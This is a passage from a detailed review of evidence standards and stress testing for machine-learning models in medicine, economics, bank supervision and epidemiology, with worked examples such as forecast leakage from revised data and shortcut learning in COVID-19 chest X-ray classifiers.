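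Poor reporting also makes it hard to judge whether a study was sound. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the older version of PROBAST partly because many of the studies predated the new one. Its authors expected a full assessment with the new version to reveal mostly missing information rather than demonstrated bias. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system that should make it easier to compare compliance with the guideline between medical fields.

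### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of diagnostic software. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what an application should contain. The draft recommends that companies report performance for relevant subgroups as well as overall, and that their test data represent the patients the product is meant for and the conditions in which doctors will use it. It also discusses plans for monitoring performance after sale. It does not set a common list of altered images or records that every product must handle correctly.

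Neither draft nor final FDA guidance binds companies, and a company may use another method if it satisfies the underlying law. But FDA reviewers decide whether the product can go on sale, so an applicant has a much stronger reason to follow the guidance than a researcher has to follow a checklist that the journal does not enforce.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. As adopted, it classifies AI in a medical device as "high-risk" if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, developers must also protect a system against inputs designed to make it fail.

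Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. Together, the two articles come closer to requiring stress tests than any of the reporting guidelines, because a developer must state what the system should achieve and then check it. But the Act does not specify which changes a system must withstand. One developer might test a skin classifier on blurred photographs and another on photographs from a new camera, and both could argue they had complied.

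Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A clinic would learn from this about a performance gap between skin types, but the article does not limit how large the gap can be.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

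### What trials and monitoring can reveal

Stress tests have three main rivals as evidence: external validation, trials and monitoring after a product goes on sale. All three use real patients, which makes them better guides to average performance but much less likely to expose a rare flaw. If a flaw affects a share p of patients, the chance that a study of n patients includes at least one affected case is

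1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw affects one patient in 1,000, a study of 500 patients has only a 39% chance of including anyone affected. Even then, a single wrong answer would look like any other error. A stress test can put the suspected cause into every image, if someone has thought of it. The test can be run before the model has affected anyone's treatment, and a SPIRIT-AI protocol already has a place to report the result, under existing evidence.

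Monitoring covers many more people. With 5,000 patients, the chance of including a case of the same flaw is over 99%, but the error can be hard to recognise. Suppose a clinic takes biopsies only from patients whose lesions the skin classifier calls malignant. If the classifier catches 40 melanomas and misses 10, the biopsies will confirm the 40 and reveal any false alarms. The clinic will learn about the other 10 only if those patients return or someone checks a sample of the lesions the classifier cleared.

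Real use also reveals problems that have little to do with the model's accuracy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) examines a Google system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, used in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the images. The system was designed to reject photographs too poor to assess, and it rejected 393 of the first 1,838, or 21%. Many clinics could not darken the room enough for good photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the results. If the system rejected a patient's photograph, the patient was supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

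A stress test with dark photographs could have shown that the system would reject them, but not how often nurses would have to take such photographs or how a rejection would affect a patient who had to take another day off work to travel. A trial could also have hidden the problem, because the CONSORT-AI rule on input data would have allowed researchers to exclude patients with poor photographs from the start and report accuracy only for the rest.

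An accurate model may also fail to help the people who use it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reported a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Testing only the model would have suggested a large benefit that the doctors did not get. Models are now much stronger, but a higher score for a model working alone would still not show how much it helps doctors.

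Using AI may change how well doctors work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

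The doctors may have come to depend on the system. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload could also explain the drop. Settling the question would require studying the doctors, because testing the model's outputs cannot measure how doctors perform when the model is switched off.

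## Evidence standards in economics and public policy

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* cites three articles to support its claim about standards of evidence in economics and public policy. The articles discuss what economists can learn from a model that predicts well, and when a good prediction is enough for a good decision. None of them recommends testing models on designed inputs, whereas medical guidelines at least list the tests that researchers should report.

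### Ten models of house prices

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, introduced economists to the subject by predicting the values of American homes. One of their methods was the *lasso*, a form of linear regression that chooses weights β to minimise

Σ_i (y_i − x_i·β)² + λ Σ_j |β_j|

Here y_i is the value of home i and x_i lists its features. The second term penalises large weights, so the lasso sets many weights to zero, which drops those features from the prediction.

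Mullainathan and Spiess divided their data into ten parts and fitted a lasso to each. The ten models predicted about equally well but selected different features, with few appearing consistently, which is an example of underspecification in a simple linear model.

The lasso can keep different features in different samples because some features can stand in for others. Suppose floor area and number of rooms, measured on the same standard scale, are always equal. A weight of 2 on area and 0 on rooms then gives the same predictions as 0 on area and 2 on rooms, with the same penalty of 2λ. In real data the two features are nearly equal, and small chance differences between samples determine which one the lasso keeps.

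Mullainathan and Spiess therefore warn economists not to treat the selected features as a guide to what determines house prices. They judge predictions by a held-out test. A stress test could also distinguish the two models in the example. For a home one unit above average in rooms and one unit below in area, the first model predicts a value 2 units below average and the second predicts 2 units above. Such homes are rare, so the two models would score almost the same on a held-out test.

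### When a prediction is enough

The article cited for public policy is *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2015). It distinguishes decisions that need a prediction from decisions that need a causal estimate. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to predict rain. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance has to know whether dancing causes rain. If π is the payoff, X the action and Y the outcome, the effect of the action on the payoff is

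dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The size of the first term depends on Y, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. Calculating the second term requires knowing the causal effect of X on Y. This term is zero for the umbrella because an umbrella does not affect the rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets little benefit. Of 98,090 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, 1.4% died in the month after surgery and another 4.2% in the following eleven months. The researchers used insurance claims to predict the later deaths, leaving out the first month because the surgery could have caused those deaths. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with eligible patients of median risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year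 and free $158 million for people who would benefit.

The evidence is again a held-out test, which compares predicted risks with actual deaths. It supports the belief that the model can identify patients who are likely to die soon, at least among patients like those in the data. The recommendation also assumes that these patients would not have gained unusually large pain relief, and accurate predictions of death are not evidence for that.

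Athey's *Beyond Prediction* (2017), the third article, discusses other gaps between a prediction and a decision. A city might send its safety inspectors to the buildings with the highest predicted risk, although inspections may prevent more harm elsewhere, for example where owners can fix the faults cheaply. Athey also raises three concerns about models in use:

- **Stability.** A relationship that held when the developers collected the data may not hold later or in another place.
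- **Manipulation.** People who know which features a model uses can change those features without changing what the model is supposed to predict.
- **Changed incentives.** Owners who learn that inspectors rarely visit buildings like theirs may spend less on safety.

Testers could turn the first two concerns into stress tests by running the model on later data, or by altering the features that applicants can easily change and measuring how far the score moves. Changed incentives are harder to test because the data depend on the model f. In the notation used for held-out tests, the distribution P becomes P(f), and nobody can sample from P(f) before people have reacted to f. A tester can only guess at their reactions or try the model in a few places first. Athey asks decision-makers to understand these assumptions but does not prescribe a test for them.

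### Outcomes that a decision hides

Policy data often lack the outcomes that a test needs. For example, when judges in New York decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, they are supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Researchers can observe whether released defendants return, but not whether jailed defendants would have.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 whose families came to the hearing, and 6 of them miss their court date. Sixteen of the other 40 would have missed theirs if the judge had released them. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a risk of 10% for anyone with this record, and a held-out test on other released defendants will confirm that figure. The true risk for all 100 is 22%. A larger held-out set would not correct the error, because the judge used information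 that the data do not contain.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial solution that uses differences between judges. Courts in New York assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If each sees 100, a lenient judge might release 90, of whom 18 miss their court date, and a strict judge might release 80, of whom 14 do. An algorithm then chooses which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. If 6 of those 10 had missed their date, 12 of the remaining 80 did so. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge with two fewer missed dates, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

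The method can show what would happen if an algorithm jailed some of the people whom lenient judges released, but not what would happen if it released people whom those judges jailed.

The study's best-known results come from a simulation that goes beyond this method. In it, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. To get these figures, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records, and this kind of estimate goes wrong in the example of the 100 defendants. The percentages are therefore less certain, and the comparison between judges is stronger evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do.

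The researchers also set aside 203,338 cases until the final version of the paper to guard against overfitting. But these cases came from the same courts and years as the rest, so testing on them could not show how the algorithm would perform in another city.

Some stress tests avoid the problem of missing outcomes. If a defendant's neighbourhood must not affect the predicted risk, a tester can change the neighbourhood in the record and compare the two predictions, without knowing whether the defendant would have returned to court. Economists have long used similar comparisons to test people's decisions. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Employers replied to 9.65% of résumés with typically white names and 6.45% of those with typically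 Black names, a difference the researchers could measure without knowing who would have done the job well.

### New settings and missing households

Economists run shifted evaluations, though not usually under that name. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared theories of how people value risky gambles with general machine learning methods such as random forests. It used 44 sets of experimental data with different participants and gambles. The machine learning methods predicted better when the training and test data came from the same set, but the economic theories predicted better when the models were fitted on some sets and tested on others. Someone choosing between the models by their held-out scores would therefore have picked the worse one for a new group of people.

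Andrews and colleagues also derived intervals for the error to expect in a new setting. A simpler case shows the reasoning. Suppose someone tests a fixed model in n settings drawn at random from some larger pool, then draws one more. Each of the n + 1 settings is equally likely to produce the largest error, so the chance that the new one does is

1/(n + 1)

With 19 earlier settings, this chance is 5%. The guarantee depends on the random draw, and researchers rarely choose countries or courts at random.

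Findings about *microcredit*, small loans to people in developing countries, may not hold in other countries or at later times. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) discusses an analysis that combined randomised trials from seven countries. Even if those countries were a random sample, there would be a one in eight chance that the next country produced a larger error than any of the seven. Governments will also use the results to make future decisions, though all the trials took place in the past.

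Broderick and colleagues divide an analysis into four steps at which trust can fail: choosing the data, turning the question into a mathematical problem, choosing an algorithm and writing the code. The microcredit trials show that it can fail in the early steps. All seven trials measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption. An average gain in profits could also come from a few very successful borrowers while most gained nothing, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of the average might not answer a government's question.

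Their other case is a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*. Some of the model's assumptions about how opinion in different states moves together were flawed. The forecasters noticed some of the errors only after publication, when they saw implausible ranges in its predictions, and had to revise it publicly. A test with imagined results, such as a surprise win in one state, might have exposed the fault earlier.

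A related test removes data instead of adding new settings. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Broderick, Giordano and Meager asked whether dropping a few observations could overturn a study's conclusion. Trying every possible group of 15 households among 16,560 would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

θ(without S) ≈ θ − Σ_{i in S} ψ_i

Here θ is the estimated effect, S is the group of households to drop, and ψ_i is the influence of household i, or roughly how much the estimate depends on that household. The researchers rank households by influence, drop the most influential ones and recalculate the estimate exactly.

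In the Mexican microcredit trial, access to loans appeared to reduce business profits by $4.55 every two weeks. Dropping one household from the analysis made the estimate positive, and dropping 15 made it positive and statistically significant. One household can matter this much because business profits vary enormously. If 8,000 households had access to loans and one of them lost $40,000, that loss would lower the group's average profit by $5.

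The change of sign is less damaging than it sounds. The original estimate had a standard error of $5.88, so its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of about $16 to a gain of about $7, and readers already had no good reason to believe the sign. The significant result after dropping 15 households is more worrying, because it means that fewer than one household in a thousand could change a reader's conclusion. But those 15 are the worst possible choice, and dropping 15 at random would almost never have such an effect. In this respect the test resembles an adversarial search, though it tests a conclusion drawn from data rather than a predictor.

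### Language models as research assistants

Economists increasingly use language models to analyze texts and make predictions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, set out when this is valid. For prediction, the model's training data must not include the researcher's test data. A model that appears to predict share prices in 2019 from that year's headlines may have been trained on text that reports what happened next. Ludwig and colleagues recommend open models with documented training data, so that researchers can check for this overlap.

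When a language model measures something, such as the topic of a speech, researchers also need correct labels for a sample of the texts. Suppose a model classifies 40% of 10,000 speeches as being about the economy. Researchers then read a random 500. They find 50 that the model wrongly included and 10 that it wrongly left out, so the model's figure is too high by 40/500, or eight percentage points. The corrected estimate is

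40% − 8% = 32%

with an uncertainty of about three points either way. The model was right on 88% of the sample, yet its uncorrected estimate was too high by a quarter. In a study of how speeches differ between parties, the errors could do more damage if the model made them more often for one party than for the other.

The random sample comes from the researchers' own texts, so this is a held-out test with a correction added, not a stress test. It justifies trust in one estimate from one collection of texts. Ludwig and colleagues came closer to a stress test when they changed the model and the prompt's wording in a study of the US Congress. Their estimates for the same question varied substantially and sometimes changed sign.

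### What American bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervision has come closest to formally requiring stress tests of models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It covered the models that banks use to approve loans, value assets and calculate how much capital they need, unlike the annual stress tests, which examine the banks themselves.

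Under the 2011 guidance, developers should examine a model's behaviour over a range of inputs, including extreme values, and in market conditions outside ordinary expectations. Where appropriate, banks should also make small changes to the inputs, one at a time and several together, to check that the outputs stay within an expected range. The guidance describes "model stress testing" over a wide range of inputs as beneficial to banks, which is weaker than saying they should do it.

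A tester of a model that predicts loan defaults might raise an applicant's income from $40,000 to $40,400. If the predicted risk jumps from 5% to 9%, the model is unstable. The tester might then try an income of zero or $10 million to find where the predictions stop making sense. The first test checks that small changes have small effects, and the second checks that the model works within known limits. A model could pass both and still rely on a shortcut, such as using an applicant's postcode as a proxy for race, if its predictions changed smoothly from one area to the next.

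The guidance also covers what should follow from a failure. Managers should consider changing the model, relying on it less, restricting its use or replacing it, and should reject it if the defects are too severe. People with no stake in the result should generally do the validation, and banks should validate any material change to a model. According to the Federal Reserve's accompanying letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), banks should review each model at least once a year. None of the medical reporting guidelines makes recommendations this extensive.

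The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, no longer mentions extreme values, small changes to inputs or model stress testing. Its examples of testing are tests on new data and later periods, comparisons of alternative assumptions and methods, and checks of data quality. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

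The new guidance applies to conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI (systems that take actions themselves). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the agencies' plan to ask for information about banks' use of these excluded systems. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems with AI, especially agents, for themselves.

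In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess these excluded systems. It calls them "super intelligence", a term that also covers ordinary AI. Examiners may judge a system by the possible consequences of failure instead of its technical sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Testing is one of the framework's sixteen components. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. But the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks either.

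### Tests chosen by the people affected

Under all these rules, the bank or developer decides which inputs to test. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that everyone with an interest in a system should be able to contribute a test, including activists, journalists and the people its decisions affect. Each contributor collects examples and sets a pass mark in advance. A system is "fair with respect to" a collection of tests if it passes all of them, so any claim of fairness has to specify the examples and who collected them.

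The proposal addresses a weakness of fairness formulas. A court that decided every case by coin toss would make terrible decisions, yet it would satisfy one common formula because it would treat all groups alike on average. It would fail a test made up of real cases with known answers. Contributors can also keep their examples secret so that developers cannot train on them.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that the more varied tests a system passes, the less likely it is to be using shortcuts. That is reasonable if the tests would expose different shortcuts, but ten tests that all miss the same shortcut add little evidence that the system isn't using it. The pass mark also matters, because a test may consist of a single example, such as a photograph of a person to which a system once attached a non-human label. If a test of 100 examples is split into 100 single-example tests, a system must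 get every example right to pass them all. A system that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would do this only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The company that runs the system digitally signs its predictions to prove which version of the model produced them. It calculates a *hash*, a short code that depends on all the model's weights, and uses it to generate a private key and a public key. The company signs each prediction with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Without these signatures, a company accused of discrimination could quietly update the model and deny that it had ever behaved differently.

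The signature alone does not prevent cheating, because a company could generate the keys from one model and make its predictions with another. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that independent researchers, bound by oath and confidentiality agreements, could repeat both steps. The researchers would need full access to the model, and they would have to be able to reproduce its predictions exactly, which is difficult when a system uses randomness or retrieves data that change.

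Outsiders often cannot query a bank's loan model, and those who probe a system over the internet may face legal action. People who contribute tests may also want incompatible things. Two groups could even give different correct answers for the same case, so no system could pass both tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately offer no formula for combining the results and leave such conflicts to discussion. This keeps disagreements visible, but a bank or court still has to decide whether to use the system, and the proposal does not specify who has the final say.

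Missing outcomes also limit what contributors can test. A group that represents rejected loan applicants can collect their applications, but it cannot know which applicants would have repaid. It could avoid this by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés. However, Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow only real examples, because dishonest contributors could otherwise invent inputs to make any system pass or fail. Taken literally, their rule would exclude the altered application.

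## Evidence standards in epidemiology

Epidemiologists study what causes disease and how it spreads, and they usually cannot run experiments. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* cites one of their guidelines to support its claim about standards of evidence. It also simulates an epidemic in which models that fit the early data equally well give very different forecasts.

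### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The simulation uses the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. The numbers change over time as follows:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease. D is the average number of days a person stays infectious.

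D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so a fitting program only had to recover β and D from the early infection counts. At that stage almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate r = β − 1/D. The early counts determine r, but many pairs of β and D give the same r.

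Suppose r is 0.1 per day, which means that infections double about once a week. A disease with D = 7 and β = 0.243 fits, and so does one with D = 28 and β = 0.136. The basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects at the start, is

R₀ = βD = (r + 1/D) · D = 1 + rD

This gives 1.7 for the first disease and 3.8 for the second. To find the size of the peak, divide the equation for I by the equation for S, which removes time:

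dI/dS = −1 + N/(R₀S)

Integrating from the start of the epidemic, when S is about N and I is about 0, gives

I = N − S + (N/R₀) · ln(S/N)

Infections peak when dI/dt is zero, which happens at S = N/R₀. The share of the population infected at the peak is therefore

I_peak/N = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

At the peak, about 10% of the population is infected with the first disease and 39% with the second. In a city of a million people, hospitals would have to prepare for either 100,000 or 386,000 simultaneous infections. With D = 1 the peak would be only 0.4%, so the range can easily become much wider. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two forecasts with peaks "orders of magnitude apart".

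The models can also predict different effects from the same policy. If a lockdown halves β, r falls to −0.02 for the first disease and to 0.03 for the second, so the lockdown would end the first epidemic but only slow the second.

In the simulation, the fitted values depended on the starting value of D in the program's search. Changing how the researchers drew these starting values also changed the distribution of forecasts. A modeller who runs the program many times and reports the range of results may therefore be reporting the effect of an arbitrary choice rather than uncertainty about the disease.

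### Later data and outside data

According to D'Amour and colleagues, modellers who inform policy deal with this problem by testing their models on forecasting, which the paper counts as stress testing, and by using outside data to narrow the choice of β and D.

A forecasting test fits the model to data up to some date and compares its predictions with what happened next. This is a shifted evaluation, because fewer people can still catch the disease in the later period. But the test can distinguish the two diseases only if the later period is late enough. After 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates are 0.098 and 0.099, which are too close to distinguish using real case counts. After 10% they are 0.076 and 0.086, but by then a government may already have had to decide on a lockdown.

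Outside data can help sooner. If studies show that patients are infectious for about a week, D is about 7, and the known growth rate then determines β. An estimate of five to nine days would still allow a peak from 6% to 14%, but would rule out 39%. Surveys of how often people meet give some information about β, which also depends on how easily the disease spreads at each meeting.

In a real epidemic, β also changes because people change their behaviour. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses language models to estimate these changes. At each forecast date, a language model received only information available up to that week and estimated people's contacts in the following week. An epidemic model then projected infections, and the language model used that projection to estimate contacts for the week after. Repeating this for four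 weeks improved forecasts of hospital admissions, especially for the later weeks.

The language model may still have learned in training how the epidemic developed. But the estimated contacts were least accurate when policies changed after the forecast date. A model that had memorized the later policies should have avoided those errors, so this is some evidence against a large leak. It also means the forecasts are least reliable just before a major policy change.

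### Forecasts tested on revised data

In the United States, research teams submit weekly forecasts to shared platforms called Forecast Hubs, which also combine them into an *ensemble* forecast. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates the one for COVID-19. Teams forecast ranges as well as single numbers. For a range from l to u that should contain the true number with probability 1 − α, the score is

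(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance of the true number from the range)

Suppose a team forecasts an 80% chance that a state will have between 100 and 200 admissions. If the true number is 150, the score is 100, the width of the range. If the true number is 250, which is 50 above the range, the score is 100 + 10 × 50 = 600. The *weighted interval score* combines the scores for several such ranges with the error of the central forecast. Lower scores are better.

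A model's score should be compared with a baseline. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) reports that one influenza model scored 30, while the ensemble scored 19.6 and a naive forecast scored 22.3. Lower scores are better, so the naive forecast would have been a better choice than the model.

Aygün and colleagues (2025) reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that their system, ERA, beat the CDC ensemble. ERA uses language models to write and improve forecasting programs. In a retrospective test on the 2024/25 COVID-19 season, its average score was 25.9 and the ensemble's was 29.1, an 11% improvement, since lower scores are better.

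Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced this improvement to revisions in the data. Hospitals often report late, so the figures for a given week change afterwards. If a state first reports 60 admissions and later corrects this to 100, the teams in the ensemble had to start from 60, but a program tested after the season can start from 100. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the last available figure later changed, and divided ERA's average score by the ensemble's in each group.

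| Later change in the last figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's score relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had a large advantage where the figures changed most and none where they hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for 20% of the total improvement. This stratified evaluation revealed a fault in the test rather than in the predictor.

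Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains almost all of the improvement. They are probably right, although weeks with large corrections, such as those around Christmas, may also be harder to forecast for other reasons. Rerunning ERA on the figures available at the time would settle the question.

In the 2025/26 season, a revised version of the system submitted forecasts in real time and ranked first for all three diseases it covered. These forecasts could not use later corrections, so they are much better evidence that the system works. Bracher and Funk point out that the method had changed substantially and that rankings can vary a lot over time, so the result does not show that the earlier test was sound.

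A real-time test also covers only the places and events of one season. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tests 17 influenza models separately on new periods and new regions, since success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

### What the epidemiologists' guideline requires

For epidemiology, D'Amour and colleagues cite *Guidelines and recommendations for ensuring Good Epidemiological Practice (GEP)* (Hoffmann, Latza and colleagues, 2019). It gives the German Society for Epidemiology's advice on planning, running and analysing studies, and is not about forecasting. Unlike the medical reporting checklists, it covers what researchers should do as well as what they should report, though researchers may depart from it if they can justify doing so.

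Researchers should examine possible bias with *sensitivity analyses* planned in advance. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people answer a health survey and 60 of them, or 10%, have a disease. If the rate among the other 400 were 5%, the overall rate would be 8%, and if it were 20%, the overall rate would be 14%. The analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on an assumption about people who did not answer.

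A sensitivity analysis like this tests a study's conclusion rather than a trained predictor, so it is not a stress test. The guideline comes closest to stress testing in one sentence on machine learning, which recommends validating results on external data. This can test a model on shifted data, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not specify how the new data should differ or what result would be good enough. They also advise that someone not involved in the analysis reproduce all the results before publication. This would catch a programming error but not a model's reliance on a shortcut, because repeating the same analysis would give the same misleading result.

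Therefore, unless external validation counts as a stress test, the guideline does not support the claim that stress tests are becoming part of epidemiology's standards of evidence.

### Negative controls

Epidemiologists do have a method that closely resembles a contrastive evaluation. A *negative control* is an exposure or outcome that researchers choose because they should find no effect. If they find one anyway, something is wrong with the study. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give their two conditions:

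- The control has no causal connection with the exposure or outcome under study.
- The control is subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces.

For example, *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over. During flu seasons, vaccinated people were 0.56 times as likely to die as unvaccinated people, an apparently large benefit. But before the season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent, they were only 0.39 times as likely to die. The two groups must already have differed in their risk of death, because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

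After the season the ratio was 0.74, so the bias faded over time. If it faded steadily, the bias alone would produce a ratio of about √(0.39 × 0.74) = 0.54 during the season, close to the observed 0.56. The study was therefore not good evidence that the vaccine reduced deaths, though a bias this large could also have hidden a real benefit. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not remove the bias and moved the estimates further from 1.

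The test with pasted rulers follows the same logic, but the tester can change one thing and leave everything else the same. Epidemiologists must find a suitable control in existing data, and they cannot verify that it shares the biases of the original comparison. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave a reason for assuming that the biases were shared.

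A negative control can also be misleading. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that an apparent effect in the control may come from a bias that the main comparison does not share, and that two opposite biases can cancel out. A small study may also find no effect because its estimates are imprecise.

Negative controls can miss errors that hide real effects. A study whose vaccination records were essentially random would find no effect of vaccination on anything, so it would pass every negative control, just as a model that always makes the same prediction passes every invariance test. For such cases, Bots and colleagues suggest *positive controls*, in which researchers check that the study finds an effect they already know exists.

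With many negative controls, researchers can estimate how large the bias usually is. Suppose a database suggests that a drug raises the risk of a disease by 60%. The logarithm of this relative risk is 0.47, with a standard error of 0.1, so the result looks highly significant. The researchers then run the same analysis on 50 drugs that do not cause the disease. The logarithms should average zero, but they average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 after allowing for chance. The corrected test statistic is

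(0.47 − 0.2) / √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 1.2

which is no longer significant. The correction assumes that the 50 drugs are subject to similar biases to the drug under study. It also makes real effects harder to detect.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers reported many AI systems that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar systems to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset, which followed common practice at the time, combined 408 images from scientific publications and websites, about three-quarters of them showing COVID-19 patients, with 112,120 images of other patients from a single American hospital. A system could therefore use any difference between the sources as a shortcut for identifying COVID-19. The second dataset came from hospitals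 in one region of Spain.

The classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset used for training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs do not fully explain it. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models to allow for randomness in training.

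Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between images of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the uninfected patient. For the infected patient, it fell only from above 99.9% to 98.8%, so other cues must have been enough for that diagnosis.

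The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a negative control. None lowered the infected patient's score as much as swapping the letters did, and only four raised the healthy patient's score more. Without this comparison, the researchers could not have told whether the change came from the letters or from the editing itself.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for machine learning, can miss shortcuts that also work at the hospitals used for the test. DeGrave's team found that its own classifiers used such a shortcut. In both of the team's datasets, the shoulders tended to be closer to the top edge in images of COVID-19 patients, so their position could help a classifier at the new hospitals too. When the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners in an image without COVID-19, the classifier's estimated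 probability of COVID-19 rose.

A patient's sex could work in the same way. The researchers trained networks to recognise sex, and these were still highly accurate on the other dataset, with AUROCs of about 0.95 or more. If COVID-19 were more common among men at all the hospitals, a classifier could improve its score everywhere by recognising men. Stratifying the evaluation by sex would expose a classifier that did nothing else, because it would do no better than guessing on men alone.

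## AI agents in staged scenarios

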